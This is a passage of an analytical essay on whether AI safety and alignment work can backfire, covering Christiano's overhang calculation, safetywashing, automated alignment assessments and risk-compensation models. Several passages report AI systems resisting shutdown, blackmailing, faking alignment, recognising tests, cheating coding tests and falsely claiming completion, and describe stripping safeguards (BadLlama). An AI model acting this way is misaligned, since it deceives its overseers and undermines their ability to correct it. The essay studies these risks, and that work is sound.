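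The same mechanism is an argument against pausing. A participant in the debate over *AI pause will likely backfire* pointed out that after a temporary slowdown, progress may partly catch up with its old trend. Powerful AI would come later, but the critical period just before it would be shorter. Supporters of a pause answer that a real pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, so no overhang would build up. This answer is sound if the pause covers everything, but weaker if a company only holds back a training run while its suppliers keep making chips.

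### Christiano's break-even calculation

Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and later founded the Alignment Research Center, put numbers on the argument in early 2023. If a discovery made AI look a year more advanced than it otherwise would, he thought it very plausible that powerful AI would arrive only half a year sooner. Chip production, rising investment, training new researchers and building products all take time, and one improved model doesn't move them ahead by a year. The world would therefore lose a year with weak AI but regain half a year with strong AI.

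Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much more people can do with the later time. If *r* is the number of years regained and *v* is the value of a later year compared with a present one, then

**net gain = *r* × *v* − 1**

measured in present years. The exchange breaks even when *v* is 1/*r*. Christiano's own example breaks even exactly, because half a year at twice the value makes up for the lost year.

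| Years regained (*r*) | Value of a later year (*v*) | Net gain in present years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3 | +0.5 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 2 | +0.8 |
| 0 | any | −1 |

The result rests on guesses, and small changes in them reverse it. When Christiano applied the idea to language model agents (programs that have a model carry out a task step by step, often with tools), his best estimate was again that half of the lost time would come back. But he was sympathetic to any fraction from zero to 0.9, a range that runs from losing the whole year to a large net gain.

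He also pointed out that *r* averages zero over all kinds of progress, because if every input to AI progress moved forward by a day, powerful AI would arrive exactly a day sooner and nobody would regain any time. *r* can be positive only for work that has received too little investment so far and that others would have taken up later anyway. He put *r* above zero for improvements in software and well below zero for improvements in chips, where a negative *r* means that pushing the work forward by a day loses more than a day.

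He thought later time was more valuable partly because researchers near the end would work with systems that actually showed the dangerous behaviour, and many more people would join them. His other reason was political. He thought policy responses depended largely on how capable AI was, that a day of policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two days a few years before, and that the value would double several more times. If visible progress alarms decision-makers into responding strongly, *v* may be four or eight, and regaining even a quarter of the lost time is enough to break even. If they get used to it instead, the political part of *v* could stay near one.

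The formula also assumes that good years can make up for lost ones, and a toy model from Christiano's critics shows how this can fail. Suppose alignment requires 1,000 person-years of research, and many people working in parallel can finish 900 of them quickly. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of sequential thinking, however many researchers join. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal because it leaves too little time for these four problems, even if the acceleration gets all 900 person-years of the parallel work done. In Christiano's break-even case, calendar time falls by half a year, which is harmless for work that depends on seeing advanced systems but a loss for work that depends on slow theoretical progress. Nobody knows how much of alignment is work of each kind.

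### When acceleration stopped helping

Christiano thought acceleration had probably changed from good to bad around the time OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, so he did not conclude that people should speed AI up. He thought the world would probably have been in a better position if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010. AI might then have reached its early 2023 level by 2018, but further growth would have been slower, because researchers would already have used the easy ideas and training runs would already have been large. Society would have had more time to respond to the risk it could see.

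In a similar thought experiment, humanity trains GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more computers, but worse ones. Few could then have raised the money to go further, and regulators would have found the work easier to control.

Christiano's critics put the turning point at GPT-2, in 2019, or at whatever event established the current way of building AI. So by 2023 both sides agreed that faster progress was harmful on balance, and disagreed mainly about how harmful. Christiano allowed that he might change his mind if safety work in 2023 proved to matter very little compared with work done near the end, because faster progress in 2023 would then have been beneficial.

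Both numbers in his formula have probably become less favourable since then. In 2023 he compared billions of dollars spent on making language models larger with perhaps millions spent on agents, and he expected to regain time because agents were so neglected. Agents are no longer neglected now that models write most of the code at major AI companies. Present years have also become more valuable, so later years need to be even more valuable to justify losing them.

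That last point is central to *Isn't it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the argument for building AI in order to study it made "somewhat more sense in 2015", though they opposed it then too. Since then, models have threatened users, pretended to share their developers' aims, resorted to blackmail and resisted shutdown in tests, and nobody fully understands why. Researchers already have enough to study for decades. A defender of Christiano could answer that later systems may fail in ways that today's can't show. But that only supports going further once researchers have learned what they can from present systems, and they are far from that point.

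### The objection from exponential growth

The critics' first objection in 2023 was that a small early push on an exponential curve has large effects later, although such a push only brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time. If capability *C* grows in proportion to itself, so that d*C*/d*t* = *kC*, a discovery that multiplies *C* by *m* shifts the whole curve earlier by ln(*m*)/*k*. With a doubling time of six months, an idea that made systems 10 percent better would bring a milestone forward by about 25 days, whether the milestone was one year away or ten.

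The critics had drawn a graph in which a "small" push brought disaster much closer, but the push they drew was equal to a third to a half of all the remaining time. The critics replied that compounding still matters, and gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment. If that investment grows at 20 percent a year, it exceeds $12 billion after ten years. But the growing gap in dollars corresponds to a constant gap in time, and time is what people need to prepare.

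This reply also applies to other kinds of growth. If the speed of progress depends only on the level already reached, a one-off jump puts the field ahead by exactly the time it would otherwise have taken to reach the new level.

But speed also depends on inputs such as chips, money and trained people. Christiano's half-year figure assumes that these grow at a pace unaffected by software, so a jump in software is followed by a slowdown until they catch up. The critics would have a good case if the jump attracted more chips, money and people. If a striking demonstration raised the growth rate itself by 5 percent, a milestone ten years away would arrive almost six months earlier, even if the demonstrated system was not a great advance.

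ChatGPT may have been such a demonstration. One critic argued that it set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and did as much for capabilities research as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that ChatGPT mattered because people had badly underestimated language models, and that they would soon have noticed their mistake anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT, so if he was right, ChatGPT brought the rush forward by only a few months. In both accounts, many people in the technology industry hurried to build more AI when they suddenly saw what it could do.

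There is hardly any data on whether a jump leads to slower progress afterwards. A researcher who looked at past advances in AI and other technologies reported that large ones did not seem to slow later progress, which would make *r* about zero. However, the data set was small, and the researcher had done no rigorous statistics and called the work "super preliminary".

### Wishful thinking and the brink

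The critics also distrusted the people making the argument. They said AI researchers can gain money, publications and prestige from capabilities work, and so will find plausible reasons for it more easily than reasons against it. They compared capabilities work done on these grounds to stealing for a good cause, which may occasionally be justified but should require unusually strong evidence. Alignment researchers who disagreed said their own incentives went the other way, because they felt uncomfortable about contributing to a possible disaster and their friends admired safety work. They also objected to raising the burden of proof when one could simply estimate the harms and benefits.

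That defence is convincing for a researcher at a non-profit but much less so for a company executive with shares to sell, and executives have more influence on the pace of progress. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if some companies had built AI only to make alignment research possible, they could stop now, because they have succeeded. They conclude that the companies that carried on never had that as their only purpose.

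Another objection is that nobody knows where it would be safe to stop, because researchers have no theory of which abilities are safe in which model. A technique that did no harm with GPT-3 might be dangerous with a stronger successor. If developers draw out every ability as soon as possible, their later models will include all of them. In the extreme case, where an overhang is the only thing delaying AGI, closing it quickly is clearly a mistake. Defenders of Christiano accept this and claim only that reducing the overhang is a benefit to weigh against the lost time.

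One critic described a hypothetical case in which closing an overhang would be plainly good. Pressing a button makes half of the remaining capabilities research happen at once, then nothing happens for half of the remaining time, and then research continues as it would have. AGI arrives on the same date as before, but everyone has had the quiet period to study much stronger systems. The button works only because nobody responds to the stronger systems by spending more or having new ideas, both of which real companies would do.

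The argument depends largely on what people do as AI approaches the dangerous level. Some capabilities researchers say they are willing to pause "when we get to the brink". A sceptical reply is that excited people will persuade themselves it is fine to continue. Several groups may also make the decisive discoveries at about the same time, and companies may fail to keep them secret. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (2026) argues that a pause will be difficult at that stage because AI that can do most jobs will be extremely profitable. But it also expresses the hope that, once AI takes people's jobs, they will dislike it enough for the political will to pause to outweigh the profits.

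In a discussion in December 2022, Christiano expected concern about AI risks to delay developers by three to six months if the risks looked significant but fairly subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario where AI turned out to be very dangerous. He thought alignment would receive 5 to 50 percent of total investment, depending on how severe the risks looked, while the more pessimistic researcher he was talking to expected 1 to 5 percent. Olson's 3.4 percent falls within the pessimist's range, but it counts staff rather than investment, and Christiano may have had a later and more frightening stage in mind. Some developers did pause in 2026, though after incidents as well as gains in capability.

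Whether acceleration does more good than harm depends partly on how likely decision-makers are to be cautious at the brink. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a later year is worth three present ones if decision-makers use it carefully and only one if they rush on. If acceleration gives up one present year and regains half a year later, it breaks even when the chance of careful use is 50 percent. Below that, it does harm. Even careful people might find half a year too short, because safety progress takes time at each stage of development, as Carlsmith argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*.

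### Second-guessing and candour

Bostrom and Häggström had a worry that doesn't depend on any of these estimates. Someone who follows the seven steps is counting on other people's reactions when they speed up a technology they consider dangerous. Bostrom calls this second-guessing, and he doubted that anyone could do it reliably. Once a message enters politics, he wrote, people will ignore it, misunderstand it or use it for their own purposes, and the result may have little to do with what the sender wanted. For example, warnings about powerful AI helped persuade the founders of the big AI companies to build it.

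He also had a moral objection. If everyone tries to outwit everyone else, the effort is wasted at best, and people find it harder to learn what others think or to win trust for their own views. He feared that strategic communication on a large scale would "kill candor". Häggström felt much the same. In what he called a nightmare scenario, everybody says whatever they consider strategically best, and eventually no one can tell what anyone believes. He therefore wasn't comfortable with the Drexler–Bostrom argument, although it would have excused his own research. (The first reader to comment on his post suggested that the nightmare had already come true.)

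In the discussion of *Superintelligence 27*, a commenter gave an example of second-guessing by suggesting that people promote robotics, because the public associates robots with dangerous AI. The commenter thought visible progress in robotics might make people take the risk seriously, even though robotics was probably "pretty tangential" to it. The commenter recognized that this was close to deception but saw no harm in it in this case. But people alarmed by robots would be worried for the wrong reason. They might demand rules for robots, and they might stop listening once they learned the motive for promoting robotics.

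Candour is less of a problem for someone who honestly reports what a system can do, because the report is useful however the public reacts. It becomes a problem again if a laboratory publishes only its most frightening or only its most reassuring results.

### Showing capabilities and creating them

Christiano made a separate case in 2023 for publishing information about what existing models can and cannot do, including test tasks, results for particular agents and descriptions of their strengths and weaknesses. He also favoured publishing small improvements in agent design that were hard to separate from the results. He wrote at the request of the Alignment Research Center's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR.

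He expected better understanding to bring several benefits. Developers who underestimate their systems will take too few precautions. For example, the right level of security against theft depends on how much damage a stolen model could do. Even careful developers may wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. Policymakers respond to dangerous capabilities, and reckless policies are harder to defend when everyone knows the facts. He thought a realistic improvement in understanding could reduce the risk by tens of percent.

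The same information may also attract investment or help researchers make faster progress. Christiano guessed that the benefits were 5 to 10 times larger than these harms, though he called the guess wild. He argued that the people most eager to build AI already knew the models well and were working about as fast as chips and staff allowed. Published results would therefore mostly inform outsiders, including the governments whose reaction he cared about. The point about informing outsiders is persuasive. The point about limited chips and staff is weaker for investors, who are also outsiders and can fund more of both.

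Commenters found two further difficulties. One was that companies might compete for the best result on a test of dangerous capabilities, as they do on other benchmarks. The evaluation team had partly avoided this by publishing how many agents completed each task, which made it harder to compare models. The other was that Christiano also tended to favour improving language model agents, because they worked in steps that humans could read. A critic replied that developers would get better agents sooner by training them on whole tasks, and that such agents would be hard to check. One commenter noted that readers can reject Christiano's view of agents and still accept his case for publishing results.

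Showing a capability can be hard to separate from creating it. Evaluators have to try different instructions and connect a model to tools to find out what it can do, and sometimes this produces an agent more capable than any that existed before. The critics of the overhang argument saw no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities. A useful test is whether others would soon have done the same thing. In 2023 an internet user set up ChaosGPT, an agent instructed to destroy humanity. Evaluators who had tried something similar beforehand, gradually and in a controlled setting, would have added almost nothing to the danger. If they had built a much better version than any user would have attempted, they would have been doing capabilities work.

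Creating new capabilities in order to make people cautious is therefore reasonable only under demanding conditions:

- Somebody else would develop the capability before long.
- Later progress slows down enough to return a good part of the lost time, which is unlikely if the new capability attracts more money.
- Decision-makers use the later time so much better that they make up for the rest.
- The necessary safety work depends more on access to strong systems than on years of slow thinking.

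All four were at least arguable in 2010. In late 2026, others would probably develop most new capabilities soon anyway, but investors respond quickly to impressive models, and researchers already have more troubling behaviour to study than they can explain. Publishing accurate results about existing models is much easier to justify, since it only has to make decision-makers more careful than it makes competitors eager.

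## The argument that alignment work and safety claims make decision-makers complacent

Safety work is supposed to protect people from dangerous systems, but it can also persuade them that a dangerous system is fine. Guest and colleagues call this the false sense of security problem and describe three main ways it could arise:

1. Alignment work makes a system look more aligned than it is, and decision-makers deploy it when better information would have stopped them.
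2. A method makes present systems very safe but does not work on stronger ones, and people conclude that AI in general is safe.
3. Companies engage in safetywashing, so outsiders can no longer tell how large the risks are.

They put this problem second in a rough ranking of four ways alignment work could backfire, but they still expect such work to do much more good than harm. They give examples but don't estimate how often false security has changed a decision.

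### Systems that look safer than they are

The robot that only seemed to grasp its object fooled its evaluators by accident. A more worrying possibility is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that people will deploy it, then pursues its own goals. In 2023 Guest and colleagues called this hypothetical because existing systems didn't seem capable of it, but it has since become harder to dismiss. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that sophisticated agents might recognise a test and avoid behaviour the testers would object to. Realistic tests of an agent's behaviour may suffer less from this than questionnaires, but good behaviour in them can still create a false sense of security.

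Safeguards against misuse can mislead in a simpler way, because users may find a workaround the developer never thought of. Guest and colleagues suggest this happened in 2016 with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft took down after trolls provoked it into posting abuse on Twitter. A safeguard may also work but cover too little. A language model may refuse to help with dangerous viruses but still give advice on other pathogens, and an official who sees the refusals may not think to ask about the rest.

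Wei Dai made a broader argument about such partial fixes in 2025. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* divides safety problems into legible ones, which company leaders and policymakers can understand, and illegible ones, which they overlook or can't follow. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while they can see an unsolved problem. If they can see only six of ten serious problems, they will deploy once researchers have solved those six, so speeding up that work brings deployment forward with the other four still unsolved. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, much like capabilities work.

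The argument depends on leaders delaying a system when they can see a problem with it. One critic expected competition to push a system out even if someone had clearly shown a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. In that case, solving a visible problem removes a danger without bringing deployment forward. The record is mixed, since OpenAI did delay training in 2026 after an incident it could see. Another critic pointed out that problems become legible gradually, and that working on a half-understood problem helps others understand it. A commenter on the same post held a view close to Dai's but did not worry much about unfounded confidence. Dai's practical advice holds up better against these objections than the claim that work on visible problems can have negative value, because making a hidden problem visible gives leaders a reason to wait without removing any they already had.

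### What Bing's chatbot taught people

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a new Bing chatbot to testers. The chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, threatened some users and told a *New York Times* columnist to leave his wife. Guest and colleagues write that Microsoft could apparently have used existing methods, particularly RLHF, to make it less blatantly misaligned. However, they suggest that Microsoft's failure to do so may have been good for the world. RLHF would not necessarily work on more capable systems, so a polite Bing might have left people with too much confidence in future AI. Instead, many more people heard about alignment problems, and the chatbot did little harm.

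The lesson came with little harm because Sydney could do almost nothing except talk. People could learn the same lesson from a model with the same faults and access to a company's payroll, but that model could do serious damage. The case for leaving faults exposed therefore weakens as systems become more capable. How much anyone learned is also unclear. Guest and colleagues cite press coverage as evidence of wider awareness, but awareness is only an early step in the alarm effect, and Microsoft kept the chatbot running with limits on conversation length.

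A developer can also reveal a fault without leaving it in the product. Guest and colleagues mention an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to be as helpful as possible but not yet to be harmless. An outside tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress and received a suggestion to assassinate leaders in the field, with names and reasons. The tester published an account of this, and the public got a version with more safety training. That seems much better than releasing the early version, though a tester's report will reach fewer people than a chatbot that insults its users.

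### Safetywashing

Adam Scholl proposed the word "safetywashing" in a July 2022 post. Lizka Vaintrob made much the same proposal in January 2023, having noticed his post only after drafting her own. Both modelled the word on greenwashing, in which a company makes itself or its products look better for the environment than they are. Scholl's example was the oil company Chevron's two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron reportedly spent little on the butterflies and many millions on television advertisements about them.

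Scholl conceded that greenwashing often does some good. He guessed that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels help the environment a little, whatever the hotel's motives. Safetywashing can also involve real work that makes a system slightly safer, but it may raise perceived safety much more than actual safety.

Scholl's AI example was a company that planned to train models to use every API in the world (an API is an interface that lets one program operate another). The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence", and Scholl understood its argument to be that the work would collect feedback about what people want. He thought the project would probably do harm, but he had read only the company's website and said he might be missing something.

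Vaintrob listed several things a company might do:

- choose whichever approach to safety is most convenient;
- talk about safety when it means that a model is unbiased and polite;
- set up a safety team and show it to journalists, but give it little power;
- spread the idea that people who worry about AI safety are crazy.

Companies have an incentive to look safe because it costs less than making powerful AI safe, which is difficult and may be expensive. Guest and colleagues add that a good reputation may help a company avoid regulation or a boycott. They also note that much alignment work makes products more useful, so a company can present work it would have done for profit as a contribution to safety. If outsiders give it credit for this, it has less reason to do work that only reduces risk.

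Food marketing provides some evidence that such claims influence people. In an American survey by C.O.nxt, a food marketing firm, claims about animal welfare or "natural" production made over half of consumers more inclined to buy meat, dairy products and eggs. But legislators have more time and more advisers than shoppers do, so AI safety claims may influence them less than food claims influence shoppers.

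Safetywashing is harder to detect than greenwashing. An inspector can measure a factory's emissions or visit a farm, but there is no agreed measure of whether a laboratory is on course to build a safe superintelligence. Vaintrob replied, fairly, that people also disagree about the right approach to food and climate. But they disagree much more about AI safety, which also makes false accusations easier. One early reader feared that the word "safetywashing" would become a "bludgeon" against anyone with a different view of safety, such as a researcher who is honestly trying to make AI safer but works on sexism in models or faulty medical diagnoses because they find the arguments about human extinction flimsy.

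Vaintrob distinguished this researcher from one who chooses such work because the harder problems look hopeless and then calls it "safety" to reassure people who are worried about something else. Outsiders can't see a researcher's motives, so it is more useful for them to check whether the company claims more than the work supports. The benchmark study by Ren and colleagues gives one way to do this, since a company should not present a score as progress in safety if it rises with general capability.

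A common reply is that companies have cheaper ways to win goodwill than research on catastrophic risk, which most people find odd. This is probably right about the general public but less convincing about engineers, because some of the best ones worry about catastrophe and want an employer who shares the worry. One critic complained that 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as ways to tackle the world's most pressing problems. The jobs included IT support and product engineering, and 80,000 Hours removed one listing. If a reputation for safety helps a company recruit people for ordinary capabilities work, it raises the ratio of capabilities work to alignment work.

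### Whether withholding safety work would help

Some critics go further and ask researchers to stop doing safety work for AI companies. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues this about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, on the grounds that safety researchers there can't catch up with engineers who keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. It also argues that the researchers' methods help the companies sell their systems, and that the researchers' findings about dangerous abilities may inspire colleagues to build new ones.

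In the discussion that followed, the post's author put more emphasis on perceived safety. AI companies depend on staff, customers, investors and regulators, any of whom could restrict them. The author argued that such open-ended systems cannot be controlled, so a safety team does little for actual safety but makes the company look responsible enough for these groups to let it continue.

The best answer came from a sceptic who doubted that outsiders can tell a good safety team from a poor one. If they can't, a company that loses its best safety researchers will look almost as responsible as before, but its systems will be more dangerous. The author called this a fair argument. If the sceptic is right, withholding safety work hardly reduces deployment, so it raises expected harm.

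The sceptic also pointed out that a team monitoring dangerous capabilities can produce bad news, which would make outsiders trust the company less. The author expected the company to use even this as marketing, by suggesting that a model that needs its own monitoring team must be powerful.

Another reply is that companies race for money and would do so without any alignment research. Some people think the faults of current AI slow its development, and fear that laboratories will treat each new alignment technique as permission to "race harder and keep the same risk". Others answer that laboratories justify racing by profit, national security and a vague belief in building things. One commenter quoted Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, as saying that people who write this kind of software always control what it will do, a confidence that apparently did not depend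 on any alignment breakthrough.

This reply works well against the claim that alignment research causes the race. It is weaker for regulators, who earn nothing from a release and may drop a planned rule because current models behave well. It does not answer the charge of safetywashing, because a company that cares mainly about money has more reason to exaggerate its safety.

### Who uses the research

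In 2024 the AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that no technical advance in safety or alignment is good for humanity in itself, because the result depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He gave three examples:

- An obedient model will also obey someone who wants help with building an unsafe one.
- Tools for understanding the inside of a model help its developers understand what they are building, and so build faster.
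- A truthful model gives true answers to a person working on something dangerous.

Critch wrote that companies almost immediately use any improvement in making AI do what people want, both in their products and in the tools their own engineers use. He had no general rule for which research was safe to advance, but he advised researchers to form an explicit picture of who will apply their work and how. He didn't oppose all progress, and was glad that OpenAI had released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public begin to deal with AI.

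One objection to Critch's conclusion was that it depends on which danger is larger. Someone who thinks AI is much more likely to cause a disaster by escaping human control than by obeying the wrong people can expect research on obedience to do good on average, even if it speeds up development. This position is reasonable, but it still requires a judgment about users, which is what Critch asked for.

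Another commenter thought frightening demonstrations were an exception, and cited BadLlama, a project that removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama model. A critic replied that the demonstration was useful because its results were public, and that a company that kept the technique to itself could simply use it to remove safeguards.

Critch's problem can arise even when everyone judges the safety of a system correctly. A dictator may understand his perfectly obedient AI well, and so may the people he uses it against. Better information about alignment would not help those people, so Critch's argument is a case for limiting who can use powerful systems and for what.

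### Misleading assessments from honest AI researchers

Companies increasingly plan to have AI do alignment research, which could make a false sense of security more likely. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, explains how this could happen even if the AI agents are not trying to sabotage the work.

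Under one plan, each generation of agents helps to check the next. Many copies of Agent N work with human researchers to study Agent N+1. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that Agent N+1 is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. At first, people choose the research questions and put the evidence together. Later, the agents invent the methods and write the assessments, and people review them much as a funding body reviews the work it has paid for.

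Two parts of this work are especially hard to check. The first is judging how well evidence from substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, applies to a very powerful system. Researchers have to rely on substitutes because nobody can safely give such a system the chance to cause a catastrophe to see whether it does. The second part is combining many uncertain results into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", because they have no clear criteria for success and human judgment about them is systematically flawed.

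If developers train an agent on human approval in such tasks, it learns to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Some will also be unlike human errors. For example, an agent might name a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers may have far more work to read than before, and may eventually be unable to follow some of the arguments.

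Ten correct papers can still add up to a wrong assessment. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming, but that all rely on the same theory of how agents behave. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose researchers initially think scheming is as likely as not. Each study always clears an agent that isn't scheming and has a 50 percent chance of clearing one that is. If the studies are independent and all ten clear the agent, the chance that it is scheming falls to about 0.1 percent. But if there is a 20 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case every study clears every agent, the same ten results leave the chance of scheming at about 17 percent, and another hundred studies based on that theory would hardly reduce it.

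Human researchers share assumptions too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse among AI agents because they have the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and similar training data. In other sciences, later work often corrects mistakes that come from shared assumptions. Physicists believed for decades in an ether that carried light, and gave it up after experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because an overconfident assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

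The paper is an argument rather than an experiment, and its evidence from current models is indirect. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task in 29 percent of samples. These figures show that models can misreport their success. But people caught the errors, so the figures don't show that reviewers will miss errors in AI research more often than in human research.

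Carlsmith is more hopeful about part of the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), he observes that much empirical alignment research looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Work that merely looks good is also less likely to earn a high benchmark score, like those that guided the agents Chen and colleagues tested, than to impress a reviewer. Someone still has to judge what a better score means for a stronger system in ordinary use, and Bowkis and colleagues worry about that sort of judgment.

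They see two main ways to train agents for such judgments, and neither is ready. One is to train an agent on an easier task and hope the skill carries over. For instance, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design a new one. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody can check directly. The other is scalable oversight, which usually breaks a difficult judgment into parts that people can check, or has two AIs debate it. Some parts will still require difficult judgments, and current methods have no good way to recombine uncertain results that depend on one another.

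Several of their proposed experiments would test the problem itself. Researchers could use completed studies that are too recent for the model to have seen, or questions whose answers experts can check but non-experts can't. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them with agents' help. They also suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people would have time to check properly. Researchers would judge these studies by how well a separate agent could predict the original conclusions from them.

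### Remedies against false confidence

Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, clear statements of what a method can't do, and deployment that a developer can reverse. Each helps with different causes of false confidence.

Outside auditors have less to gain than the developer from finding that a system is ready. They are probably the best remedy for safetywashing, especially if governments commission experts to check companies' claims and publish the results. Guest and colleagues also want these experts to praise good work, so that companies have a reason to do it. Auditors help less when a system looks safe to everyone. If they use the developer's tests, they will miss what the developer missed, and a model that can detect tests can behave well during an audit too.

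Companies can also use audits as advertising. A study of the Fair Trade movement found that major companies' involvement seemed to weaken existing standards and multiply weak certification schemes. If AI companies can choose among auditors, they may choose the least demanding one.

Stating limits is the natural remedy for complacency about methods that stop working on stronger systems. Guest and colleagues want researchers to say which hazards they have addressed and whether they expect the method to work on more capable models. Microsoft could have used RLHF on Bing and warned that the technique might fail on a successor. People would have had a safer chatbot and a reason to stay worried, though probably a less memorable reason than Bing's misbehavior. Similarly, an assessment based on ten AI-written papers should state which assumptions the papers share. But companies have little reason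 to advertise the limits of their own methods, so funders and regulators may have to require disclosure.

Reversible deployment lets a developer act after discovering that a system is more dangerous than it seemed, whatever caused the mistake. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or restrict it, as Microsoft did when it limited the length of Bing's conversations. But a company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, and Guest and colleagues report that anyone who has them can largely remove the safety features for hundreds of dollars. Withdrawing a model also can't undo permanent damage or prevent damage that occurs before release, and a company that counts on being able to withdraw a model may release it sooner.

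## How a safer system can still lead to more danger

Better information would correct false confidence, but alignment work could still backfire. A developer keeps much of the profit from a system and suffers only part of the damage if something goes wrong. Making the system safer can therefore lead a well-informed developer to deploy it while it is still too dangerous for everyone else.

### The dangerous valley

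An invented example shows how wide the dangerous valley can be. A developer gains 10 from deploying a system and loses 20 if the system causes a disaster, which has probability *p*. The developer expects to gain 10 − 20*p*, so it deploys whenever *p* is below 50 percent. Society as a whole, including the developer, gains 15 from deployment and loses 200 in a disaster, so it expects to benefit only when *p* is below 7.5 percent.

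| Chance of disaster | Developer's expected gain from deploying | Does it deploy? | Result for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | No | 0 |
| 30% | +4 | Yes | −45 |
| 10% | +8 | Yes | −5 |
| 5% | +9 | Yes | +5 |

Alignment work that cuts the chance from 60 to 30 percent makes the system twice as safe but leaves society 45 worse off. All of this harm comes from the chance falling below 50 percent, which leads the developer to deploy. After that decision, every further improvement helps.

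Early alignment work is therefore a gamble that the problem will be fully solved. Suppose a project might remove the danger completely, which would be worth 15 to society, but otherwise leaves it at 30 percent. The project needs a 75 percent chance of success to break even. Slightly lowering the ratio of capabilities work to alignment work can thus be worse than not lowering it at all, while lowering it a lot is better than either.

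The example assumes that the developer had held off deploying because of the danger. If it would have deployed at 60 percent anyway, perhaps because it feared a rival, society would have lost 105, and the same alignment work would save 60. Guest and colleagues give no example of a real system in the valley, but they note that a developer may enter it by mistake, and that the same problem arises when a developer decides whether to start or continue training. Regulators can fall into the valley too, if they gain from a deployment that harms others.

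### Changing what the developer stands to gain or lose

The developer's threshold is its gain divided by its loss, so a rule can lower the threshold by changing either number.

Liability raises the developer's loss in a disaster. If courts made it pay for another 80 of the damage, it would lose 100 and deploy only if the chance of disaster were below 10 percent. If it had to pay for all of the damage, the threshold would be 5 percent, slightly stricter than society would want, because the developer receives only 10 of the 15 in benefits. However, a company can't pay more than it owns, so if the developer owns only 20, liability leaves its threshold at 50 percent.

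Guest and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a windfall clause, which lowers the gain by having developers redistribute profits above some very high level. If the clause took 6 of the developer's 10, the threshold would fall to 20 percent, low enough to stop deployment at 30 percent but not at 10 percent.

Licensing replaces the developer's threshold with the regulator's. If the regulator allows deployment only below 7.5 percent, cutting the chance from 60 to 30 percent does no harm, because the system still can't be deployed. A government may be a better judge of the threshold than the developer because it gains less from deployment. But it still has to estimate the chance correctly, since a licence based on poor tests would let the developer deploy a system that is still too dangerous.

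These remedies work best when few developers can deploy a dangerous system. If each of ten developers independently has a 10 percent chance of deploying one, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will. Guest and colleagues therefore also recommend controlling access to very large computing clusters and protecting model weights from theft. In Gan's model of racing laboratories, the number of developers matters even more because they compete. Two laboratories would each put 11 percent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four would each put in 95 percent and run an 81 percent risk.

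### The safety-performance tradeoff

Developers also choose how ambitious a system to build. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe modelled this choice in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of the model with Trager, introduces it by asking why a safety breakthrough might fail to reduce risk. In its example, researchers make a breakthrough that lets developers align many systems with little loss of performance, and they tell every relevant company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are still as risky as before.

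A frontier is a curve that shows the best performance a developer can achieve at each level of safety. A developer that accepts more risk gets a more capable system, provided it avoids a disaster. A safety breakthrough moves the curve, so that a system with the same performance is now safer. But developers can instead use the breakthrough to build more capable systems that were previously too risky. This response, called risk compensation, can cancel the whole safety gain.

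A toy version, much simpler than the 2022 model, shows how. Let *x* be a system's performance and *s* the amount of safety knowledge, and let the chance of disaster be *x*/*s*. A developer with no rivals earns *x* if there is no disaster and nothing otherwise, so it chooses *x* to maximise

***x* × (1 − *x*/*s*)**

The developer's best choice is to set performance at *x* = *s*/2, where *s* is safety knowledge. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent whatever *s* is. If safety knowledge doubles, the developer doubles performance and the risk stays the same.

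Suppose the developer now has a rival. Each developer's chance of winning the market equals its share of their total performance, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster. Both developers now choose *x* = 0.6*s*, and the risk rises to 60 percent. In the final case, neither developer can raise performance above 100.

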